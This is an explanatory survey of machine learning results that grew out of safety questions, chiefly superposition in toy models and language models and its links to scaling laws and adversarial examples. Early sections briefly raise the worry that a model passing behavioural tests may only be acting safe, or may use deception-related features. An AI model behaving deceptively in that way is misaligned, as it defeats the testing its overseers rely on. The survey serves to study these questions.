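# Basic machine learning findings that came out of safety-motivated questions

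## Terms, and what counts as a safety-motivated finding

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Some of its researchers have produced basic scientific results about how neural networks store information, how they come to generalize, and what further training does to them. Those results raise two questions: whether a worry about safety reliably leads people to scientific questions that others would not have asked, and how far the answers changed mainstream machine learning. Answering them requires some vocabulary for networks and a rule for deciding which results count as safety-motivated.

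### Inside a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. People write the procedure that sets the weights but do not choose the weights themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result.

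A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how one of them, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, completes sentences of this type:

> When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small, an old and weak model, got 79.7% of such sentences right in the test for *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

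Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model has a table that gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, each list has 768 numbers. You can picture a vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to combine the vectors it receives into new ones. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and the much larger GPT-3 has 96. The numbers a layer produces on a given input are its activations, and together they form an activation vector. Both occurrences of "to" in the example start from the same entry in the table, but after a few layers their activation vectors differ because the model has mixed in information from the words before each one.

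A neuron is a single unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. In the most common textbook version, the function sets negative values to zero, so the activation is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input vector, w the neuron's weights and b the constant. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret than a neuron that responded almost only to first names such as "John" and "Mary". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "polysemantic" for such neurons. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is a first name". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations,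 which need not line up with any one neuron.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output back in. With h for the vector at one position, a layer does two things in turn:

- h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)
- h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

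Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. The feedforward part contains the neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and processes each position separately.

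Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the computation of a single head in *Speech and Language Processing*. The head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. To score how much position i should draw on position j, it takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the values at i and all earlier positions by their weights, adds them up, and uses another matrix to return the sum to the size of the stream. The result is the head's output at position i.

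In the example, certain heads at the final "to" attend to "Mary" and copy that name forward, while others suppress "John". Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes using causal interventions. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Their own tests supported the explanation but also showed gaps in it.

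After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Mary" and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22; at 0.05, it is about 3.0. Training computes the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on further text. GPT-3's training text came to some 500 billion tokens, according to the Stanford lecture slides *Transformers and Large Language Models*. Researchers also hold back some data as a test set, since a network can fit its training examples without doing well on new ones.

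### Fine-tuning and human feedback

Pretraining, the first stage, trains a model on a huge body of general text. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained only to predict the next word has limits as an assistant, since it may continue a request instead of carrying it out. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train the same weights on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, but the data differ and the model starts with what it has already learned. LoRA, a version of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank matrix, a small correction that the model adds to them.

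Fine-tuning on example answers requires someone to write them. For many tasks, people find it easier to judge an output than to produce a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this difference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides RLHF into three steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes two replies to the same prompt, say a request for a short story about John and Mary, and a person marks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of such judgments.
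2. **Train a reward model.** This is a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score. A common recipe assumes that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Gradient training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices.
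3. **Optimize against it.** The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

By the third step, no person is involved. The score is an estimate fitted to a finite, noisy record of human choices, which are themselves only evidence of what people want. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls preference data a proxy signal because nobody can write down human preferences as a formula, so the data has to stand in for one.

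### Why safety researchers turned to experiments

Some people who worried about advanced AI worked only on theory. Anthropic, a company that builds large language models and gives safety as its reason for existing, made the case for experiments in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that the range of possible systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore through theory alone, and that anyone who tries will fix on problems that never arise and miss ones that do. It added that much of the work needs the largest models, since these differ in kind from small ones, and conceded that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. The argument for using the largest models is convenient for a company that wants to build them. It is also incomplete, since Elhage and colleagues, at the same company, had started with transformers of two layers or fewer.

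The worries led to fairly specific questions about networks. A model that passes every behavioural test may be safe or may only be acting safe, so researchers wanted to know what it computes inside. If behaviour can change abruptly during training, a reassuring test is weak evidence about the model a short time later. RLHF optimizes a flawed measure by design, and human judges can reward an answer that is merely persuasive, so researchers also needed to know what happens when the optimization goes on for too long. Fine-tuning data specifies a narrow change, but the network has billions of weights that could produce it, and nothing guarantees that the rest of its behaviour stays the same.

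### Three checks of motive

None of these questions belongs to safety alone, and the field has no agreed boundary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and sorts papers by topic, with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) as one of three headings. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also lists interpretability under safety, whatever the researchers' motives. These choices greatly affect the count. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used a language model to classify papers and calls the definitions its main design decision, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) account for 72% of all safety papers. Sorting by topic cannot show whether motive made a difference, because it groups a linguist curious about grammar with a researcher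 worried about deception.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) counts a project as AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on bias and privacy as well as catastrophe. A definition based on aims suits a question about motive, but aims are hard to observe, so three checks have to serve as evidence of them.

The most direct test is **what the paper states**. By this test, a safety-motivated finding is a result about neural networks whose authors state a safety aim as a reason for the work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a similar test as one of their filters when they cut 2,783 candidate papers down to 383. Anyone can repeat the test, but a safety aim is easy to add to an introduction and may reflect what funders want. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that charities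 linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse engineer networks. Researchers can also have more than one motive, and Barez and colleagues name scientific curiosity as a separate reason for the same research.

The second check is **who did the work**. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted interpretability papers by whether the lead authors had entered the field through the alignment community or had close ties to academic research on language processing. A stated safety motive is somewhat more credible from a team that has worked on safety for years, but a safety team's projects are not necessarily all motivated by safety. RLHF is the usual example, because it made models more commercially valuable and people in the safety community still argued about whether it "really" was safety research. Anthropic maintained that it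 was.

Another check is **whether others were already asking** the same question. It bears most directly on what the motive achieved, but it is also the hardest to apply, because it requires reading literatures that the researchers may not have known. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities studying the insides of language models in parallel. Academics in language processing had held a dedicated workshop since 2018, while the newer group, many of them drawn in by fears of existential risk, mostly shared results on blogs and forums until mid-2023. One popular guide credited activation patching, a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. It is also possible to credit precursors too readily, since almost any question has one if it is described loosely enough. The comparison therefore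 has to be with people who were asking the same thing and had some means of answering it.

Whether a result counts as safety-motivated depends only on its stated motive. The other two checks help show how much credit that motive deserves.

### Discovering, explaining, measuring

Credit also depends on whether a paper discovers, explains or measures a phenomenon. Adversarial examples, for instance, are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong. The first demonstration of them was a discovery, and it surprised the field. Later research into why networks have this weakness explains the known phenomenon, while research that charts how the error rate changes with the size of the alteration measures it.

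A paper can do more than one of these, and none ranks above the others as science, but they support different claims about motive. If safety researchers discovered something, nobody else may have been looking for it. If they explained a puzzle that was already public, other people could have worked on it too, so the case for the motive has to rest on safety researchers having cared more about the answer or looked for a different sort of answer. If they measured an effect that people already expected, we need to explain why nobody had thought it worth measuring before.

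### The results

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Researchers have used this to explain why larger models perform better and why adversarial examples exist. They use sparse autoencoders to try to recover those features. These networks rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, and researchers have reverse engineered a small transformer that grokked modular addition. Reward model overoptimization occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many topics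 that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that does not mention the trait.

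## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Polysemantic neurons are more common in some networks than in others. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons in the early layers respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. In language models, such neurons are rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the difference in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and much of their interest came from safety. They hoped for a way to list every feature in a model, which could help people check, for example, that no feature related to deception takes part in a given computation. If each neuron stood for one feature, a list of neurons would be enough.

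Their explanation starts from the fact that text has far more properties than a layer has dimensions. Most of these properties are rare. A minor public figure, for example, may come up in fewer than one token in a million. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, though this would introduce some error. Other researchers had already proposed this, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration.

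Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. When two neurons each represent one feature, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and the layer loses no information. Random initialization can also happen to put several features on one neuron, even in a layer with more dimensions than it needs. A convincing demonstration of superposition therefore requires a network whose features the experimenter already knows.

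### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues made the features up. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. Features with a small p are called sparse. The network squeezes the n numbers into m dimensions and then tries to restore them:

- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes the weighted squared error Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², averaged over inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i.

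Before the ReLU, output i equals

|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

The middle term is interference, which occurs when other active features leak into output i because their directions overlap with W_i. In a version of the network without the ReLU, this leakage always adds more to the loss than representing an extra feature removes. The best linear network therefore keeps the m most important features at right angles to each other and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis does.

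The ReLU removes negative leaks. If only feature j is active and W_i · W_j is negative, output i falls below zero, and the ReLU sets it back to zero, the correct value. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive leaks. Serious errors then mostly come from features that are active together, which seldom happens when p is small.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show how different inputs can still become indistinguishable. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents red, green and blue by three directions 120 degrees apart. One-third red alone then lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue, so no later layer can distinguish them. If no colour contains more than two of the three primaries, every colour has its own point.

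### Training with sparse features

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with importance falling by a factor of 0.7 from each feature to the next. The linear network represented only the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became sparser, it represented more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions. They formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions, and then other arrangements. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere reproduced the basic results.

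The smallest case, which you can work out by hand, has two features and one dimension. If both features have importance 1, their directions are +1 and −1, and there is no bias, then h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, they partly cancel. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the total squared error over the two outputs averages 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected squared error from sharing is p²/3.

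The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and use the bias to guess the mean of the other, p/2. The cost is then the variance of the dropped feature, which is its mean square, p/3, minus its squared mean, p²/4. Sharing is cheaper when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7

At p = 0.1, sharing a dimension gives a loss of 0.0033, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.0308, about nine times as high. At p = 1, sharing gives the higher loss, 0.333 compared with 0.083 for dropping.

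The better arrangement changes abruptly where the two loss curves cross, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They also saw it in trained networks of this size when they varied both p and the relative importance of the second feature. Depending on these two settings, the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or represented both features in that dimension.

Comparing two candidates does not give the exact boundaries. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without a bias exactly, and found another arrangement when both features are important and often active. Both features get a weight of about 1/√2, so each output is the average of the two features and is off by half the difference between them. The total expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as from dropping one feature and guessing its mean, which a network without a bias cannot do. Redwood Research,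 an AI safety organization, found that the phase diagram is also quite different with other activation functions.

### The geometry of shared dimensions

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues expected the number of dimensions per feature to fall steadily as the features became sparser. Instead, it stayed at one-half over a wide range, because the features had formed antipodal pairs. To see what single features were doing, the team defined the dimensionality of feature i as

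D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2. The trained features clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere.

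The shapes depend on the features being alike. When the team made one feature in a pentagon much sparser, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature. The network tended to place features that often occurred together at right angles, and features that never did in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat polygons were partly a quirk of the toy model.

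*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains where the fractions come from. The paper analyzes the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of the matrix F = WWᵀ, which combines all the feature directions. An eigenspace is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor, its eigenvalue. In the paper's example, the features "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the remaining axis. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 on the axis. Each feature's dimensionality is the reciprocal of the eigenvalue there, so it is 2/3 in the plane and 1/2 on the axis.

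They proved that this structure is general if the dimensionalities of all features add up to exactly m. Every feature then lies in a single eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace spread evenly over it. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so features in one do not interfere with features in another. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the sum came close to m. The match was slightly worse for very sparse features, a few of which spread over several eigenspaces. This exception matters because Elhage and colleagues expect language models to have very sparse features.

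Width also determines whether a feature gets a direction at all. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The represented features had vectors of ordinary length, and the rest had vectors of length near zero. Wider networks represented more of the features, and wide enough networks represented all of them. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

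The cause is the same trade-off as in the two-feature example. Dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while representing it adds interference that shrinks as the network widens. With E features active on average, Guo and colleagues estimate that the two effects balance at a width proportional to E log(n/E). For their experiment, this is about 265, before multiplying by a constant of order one. Above the critical width, the loss falls roughly as 1/m, a pattern that researchers have linked to the scaling laws of language models. The derivation treats interference as Gaussian noise, so it is an approximation rather than a proof, though it matches experiments. When some features are active more often than others, the rare ones get directions last, and representing every feature requires a wider network.

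### Reading the features back

Overlapping directions are of little use unless later layers can recover the features' values. Shi and colleagues therefore define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder (a fixed procedure applied to h) recovers each feature to a chosen accuracy.

The type of decoder makes a large difference. If the features in the antipodal pair are instead simply on or off, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variance of both features as p shrinks, while the best linear decoder explains half of it, however rare the features are. Researchers often test for a feature by training a linear decoder, called a linear probe, to detect it. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not show that the feature is absent.

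The width a layer needs depends mainly on k, the number of features active at once. Garg and colleagues (2026) proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for a single linear decoder in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a linear step followed by a bias and a ReLU, as in the toy model, can identify which on/off features are active. The table gives the widths in terms of k and the total number of features, n, leaving out constants.

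| Decoder | Sufficient width | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n | Every combination of k active features, within a fixed error |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | k² | Every combination of k on/off features, for specially chosen directions |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | k log n | Almost all random combinations of on/off features, for suitable directions |
| Sparse optimization | k log(n/k) | Every combination exactly, for suitable directions |

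A rough calculation explains the difference between k and k². Even well-spread directions overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, the leaks from k active features all have the same sign and add up to k/√m, so m has to grow as k² to keep the total small. In a random combination, most of the leaks cancel. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues rules out a better linear scheme, up to logarithmic factors, which this calculation alone does not. For a fixed k, the width grows only with the logarithm of n, so a layer can hold exponentially many features as long as few are active at once.

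Sparse optimization, a method from the older field of compressed sensing, runs a separate search on each input for a small set of active features that would produce h. This search takes more computation than a linear map and a ReLU can do, but its width requirement has the same form as the critical width that Guo and colleagues found for the toy model.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 input features of declining importance, with values now between −1 and 1. The obvious circuit uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron served one feature when the features were dense. When they were sparse, the neurons served several at once, and the network computed approximate absolute values for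 more features than it had neurons.

The team traced part of the mechanism in one small network. One neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −1/2, then writes to A's output with a weight of 1/2 and to B's with a weight of 2. Feature A therefore strongly affects B's output, while B barely affects A's. A second neuron lowers B's output whenever A would interfere with it, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

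Computing the AND of every pair among n on/off inputs takes about n²/2 neurons if each pair has its own. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that far fewer can be enough if pairs share neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and set its bias so that it fires when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, they average all the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs sometimes set off the same neurons, but if few are active at once, the average stays close to the right answer. For a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of log n. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the bound contains log⁸ n, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the method may use fewer neurons only in enormous networks.

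Computing on/off results can take far more width than storing them. A layer can store n′ results in a number of dimensions proportional to log n′, provided few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how wide a network must be if its weights can be set to output any n′ chosen ANDs in any order. There are n′! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must carry about n′ log n′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has about m² weights. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, m must be at least about √(n′ log n′). Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active.

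The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every order, and a single function can need much less. The construction by Hänni and colleagues is narrower than the bound would allow, but the two results are consistent because the construction computes a fixed list of ANDs. Neither proof shows that ordinary training finds such solutions.

### Did a trained network compute more functions than it had neurons?

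Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, appeared to have a trained example of computation in superposition. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to output ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 sparse inputs. The naive solution gives one neuron each to 50 inputs and ignores the rest. The average loss on an ignored input is 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 inputs is 0.0833. The trained network's loss was lower than this. Braun and colleagues already suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but their experiments were inconclusive.

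Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The original network added the output of its neurons to a copy of the input passed through a random embedding, which mixed the inputs slightly. They showed that this is equivalent to training the 50 neurons to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. The network could lower its loss by fitting Mx without computing any extra ReLUs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with M also fell back to the naive loss as soon as they fine-tuned it without M. They did not fully explain the trained weights, but these tests undermine most of the original evidence for computation in superposition.

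Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then got the effect without M in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). Heimersheim had worked on both earlier papers. With the usual squared error, their network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. They switched to the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones, and the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The naive solution's loss was about 28 times higher than the network's.

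They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activation values onto the neurons of another input with a set of the same size, the largest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. The outputs are approximate and systematically too small. Even so, this is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, which the 2025 network probably did not perform. The result may not carry over to language models, because they are not trained with a fourth-power error and nobody knows whether their training favours shared computation in the same way.

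### Evidence from language models

To apply these ideas to a language model, researchers have to guess what its features are. They usually estimate them with sparse autoencoders, which introduce their own errors. Language models also represent some quantities along curves or in several dimensions, so the toy picture of one direction per feature is at best incomplete.

Some of the evidence still fits superposition well. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite earlier research on word vectors, in which the vector for "tie" was a combination of several directions, the strongest related to clothing and competition records. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, compared toy networks with a real one-layer language model. When features overlap, so do the connections between them, and some apparent connections are only interference. In two toy networks trained from different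 random seeds, only the useful connections matched. Comparisons between real one-layer models had shown a similar pattern. Olah and colleagues stopped the toy training early to match the real model more closely, and described their results as very preliminary.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimated that Pythia-410M, a small open language model, can hold about 27 features per dimension. They calculated this from a compressed-sensing formula and an estimate that each feature is inactive 99.2% of the time, not by counting features. They also trained narrower models to imitate a language model. Below a certain width, the loss levelled off at a floor, as expected if the narrow models had to drop features.

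Computation in superposition is harder to establish in a language model, because a successful probe is weak evidence for it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with suitable random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND, without being trained to compute them. To show that a language model uses such a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

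## Superposition as an explanation of scaling laws and adversarial examples

Superposition causes interference, so if real networks use superposition, interference should worsen their performance. Researchers have used this interference to explain why larger language models have predictably lower loss and why tiny changes to an input can make a classifier fail.

### Why larger models have lower loss

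For a language model with N weights and enough training data, the loss is close to

L = C/N^a + L₀

L₀ is the part that remains however large the model gets, partly because text itself is unpredictable. C and a are constants that researchers fit to measurements. This relation is a neural scaling law. For Chinchilla, a series of models from DeepMind, a is about 0.35, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the first term by 2^−0.35, or about 0.78, whatever the model's starting size.

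Several theories predict a curve of this shape. In some, a model learns separate skills in order of importance, and the loss follows a power law because the importance of the skills follows one. In others, the exponent depends on the geometry of the data. Both kinds of theory attribute the exponent to the data, yet similar laws appear across many architectures and tasks.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed interference as a cause of scaling laws that depends much less on the data. The paper was a runner-up for the 2025 best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

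Liu and colleagues trained the toy model from the previous section with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They controlled superposition with weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Elhage and colleagues had controlled it by making the features more or less sparse, which also changes the data. With positive weight decay, the network represented only about m features, where m is the width, and the vectors of the rest shrank to almost nothing. The network represented all the features when weight decay was negative, which lengthens short vectors.

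In the first case, weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network drops, so it is proportional to their total frequency. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, this total falls roughly as m^−(α−1), so the loss also follows a power law. When the frequencies fell exponentially instead, the loss did not follow a power law.

Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. In m dimensions, the squared overlaps between a unit vector and m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The average is the same for random directions. The squared interference from an active feature with value x therefore averages x²/m. The ReLU and the bias remove some of this interference, but the best bias shrinks along with the overlaps, so the loss should still fall as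 1/m.

At a width of 512, a typical overlap is 0.044 and its square is about 0.0020. At 1,024, they are 0.031 and 0.0010, so doubling the width halves the squared error. In the experiments, the fitted exponent was 1.01 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline.

When a language model's width doubles, only the part of its loss above L₀ should halve. If a model of width 1,024 has a loss of 2.4 and L₀ is 2.0, the predicted loss is 2.2 at width 2,048 and 2.1 at width 4,096.

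### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with 70 million to 72 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for every token. No token's vector was near zero, and the vocabularies are much larger than the models' widths, so the heads appear to be in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between token directions roughly followed 1/m, where m is the model's width, with a lot of scatter.

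They then measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted C/m^a + L₀ to all the results, where m is the model's width. C and a were the same for every model, while L₀ could differ for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the reducible loss, close to the predicted 50%. The Chinchilla results give a similar exponent of 0.88 for width, since their exponent for the number of weights is 0.35 and the number of weights in those models grows as about m^2.52.

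Shi and colleagues point out that this test assumes a lot. It uses tokens as stand-ins for features, but language models also represent grammar, facts and topics. The test also covers only the output head, so it does not show that interference in the other layers follows the same rule. Depth is also a problem because larger models in a family usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss should depend on depth.

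The 1/m prediction also fails for some data. When α was above about 1.5, the toy model's exponent rose towards 2(α−1). At α = 2, doubling the width would cut the loss to about a quarter. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies have an α near 1, where the toy model predicts 1/m, but the frequencies of a model's real features could differ.

Even a perfect match would not identify the cause, because an older theory also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. That theory treats parts of a network as noisy copies that do the same job, so their errors average out as the network widens. Liu and colleagues think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. To separate the explanations, someone would have to change the interference or the feature frequencies in a language model and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. The evidence that interference causes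 the scaling is good in the toy model but only suggestive in language models.

### How an attack could use interference

Researchers have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples either. One prominent account is that networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns in the data. According to the superposition account, the weakness comes from how the network represents its features.

Interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the changes so that their interference all pushes the output the same way. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions of length one in 100 dimensions. The squared overlaps between a target feature and all the others add up to about 10,000/100 = 100. If we ignore the ReLU, the best perturbation of length ε then moves the target's output by about 10ε. Changing only the target feature moves it by ε, and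 a random perturbation typically moves it by 0.1ε. The squared error from the best attack therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of features per dimension, n/m.

Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in their toy model. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reproduced the result with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They also tested how making a network more robust affects superposition, using adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones. This made the toy networks more robust and reduced their features per dimension, even when the sparsity of the data stayed the same. However, the number of features did not fully determine vulnerability, which dipped under their main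 attack when the features formed antipodal pairs.

### Attacks on a toy classifier

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) moved from reconstruction to classification. In their task, each of k classes has its own block of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear map E compresses all the inputs into m dimensions, and a second linear map computes a score for each class. Because the correct class is easy to recompute after an attack, the team could count only attacks that changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

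Let w_s and w_t be the directions that the network uses to score the source class and the target class. A perturbation δ changes the target's lead over the source by

(w_t − w_s) · Eδ

For a fixed length of δ, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). The attack therefore also changes the inputs of unrelated classes if their directions overlap with w_t − w_s.

The team's gradient-based attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 means the same direction. However, in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the target's lead, so a gradient attack should match it whether or not the classes overlap. In a 2026 replication, attacks matched the formula even when every class had its own dimension, but those attacks failed.

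The experiments that varied the overlap are better evidence. When there were as many classes as dimensions (m = k), the classes' directions were at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) fell steeply in both the original experiments and the replication.

| Classes per dimension | Original, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
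|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

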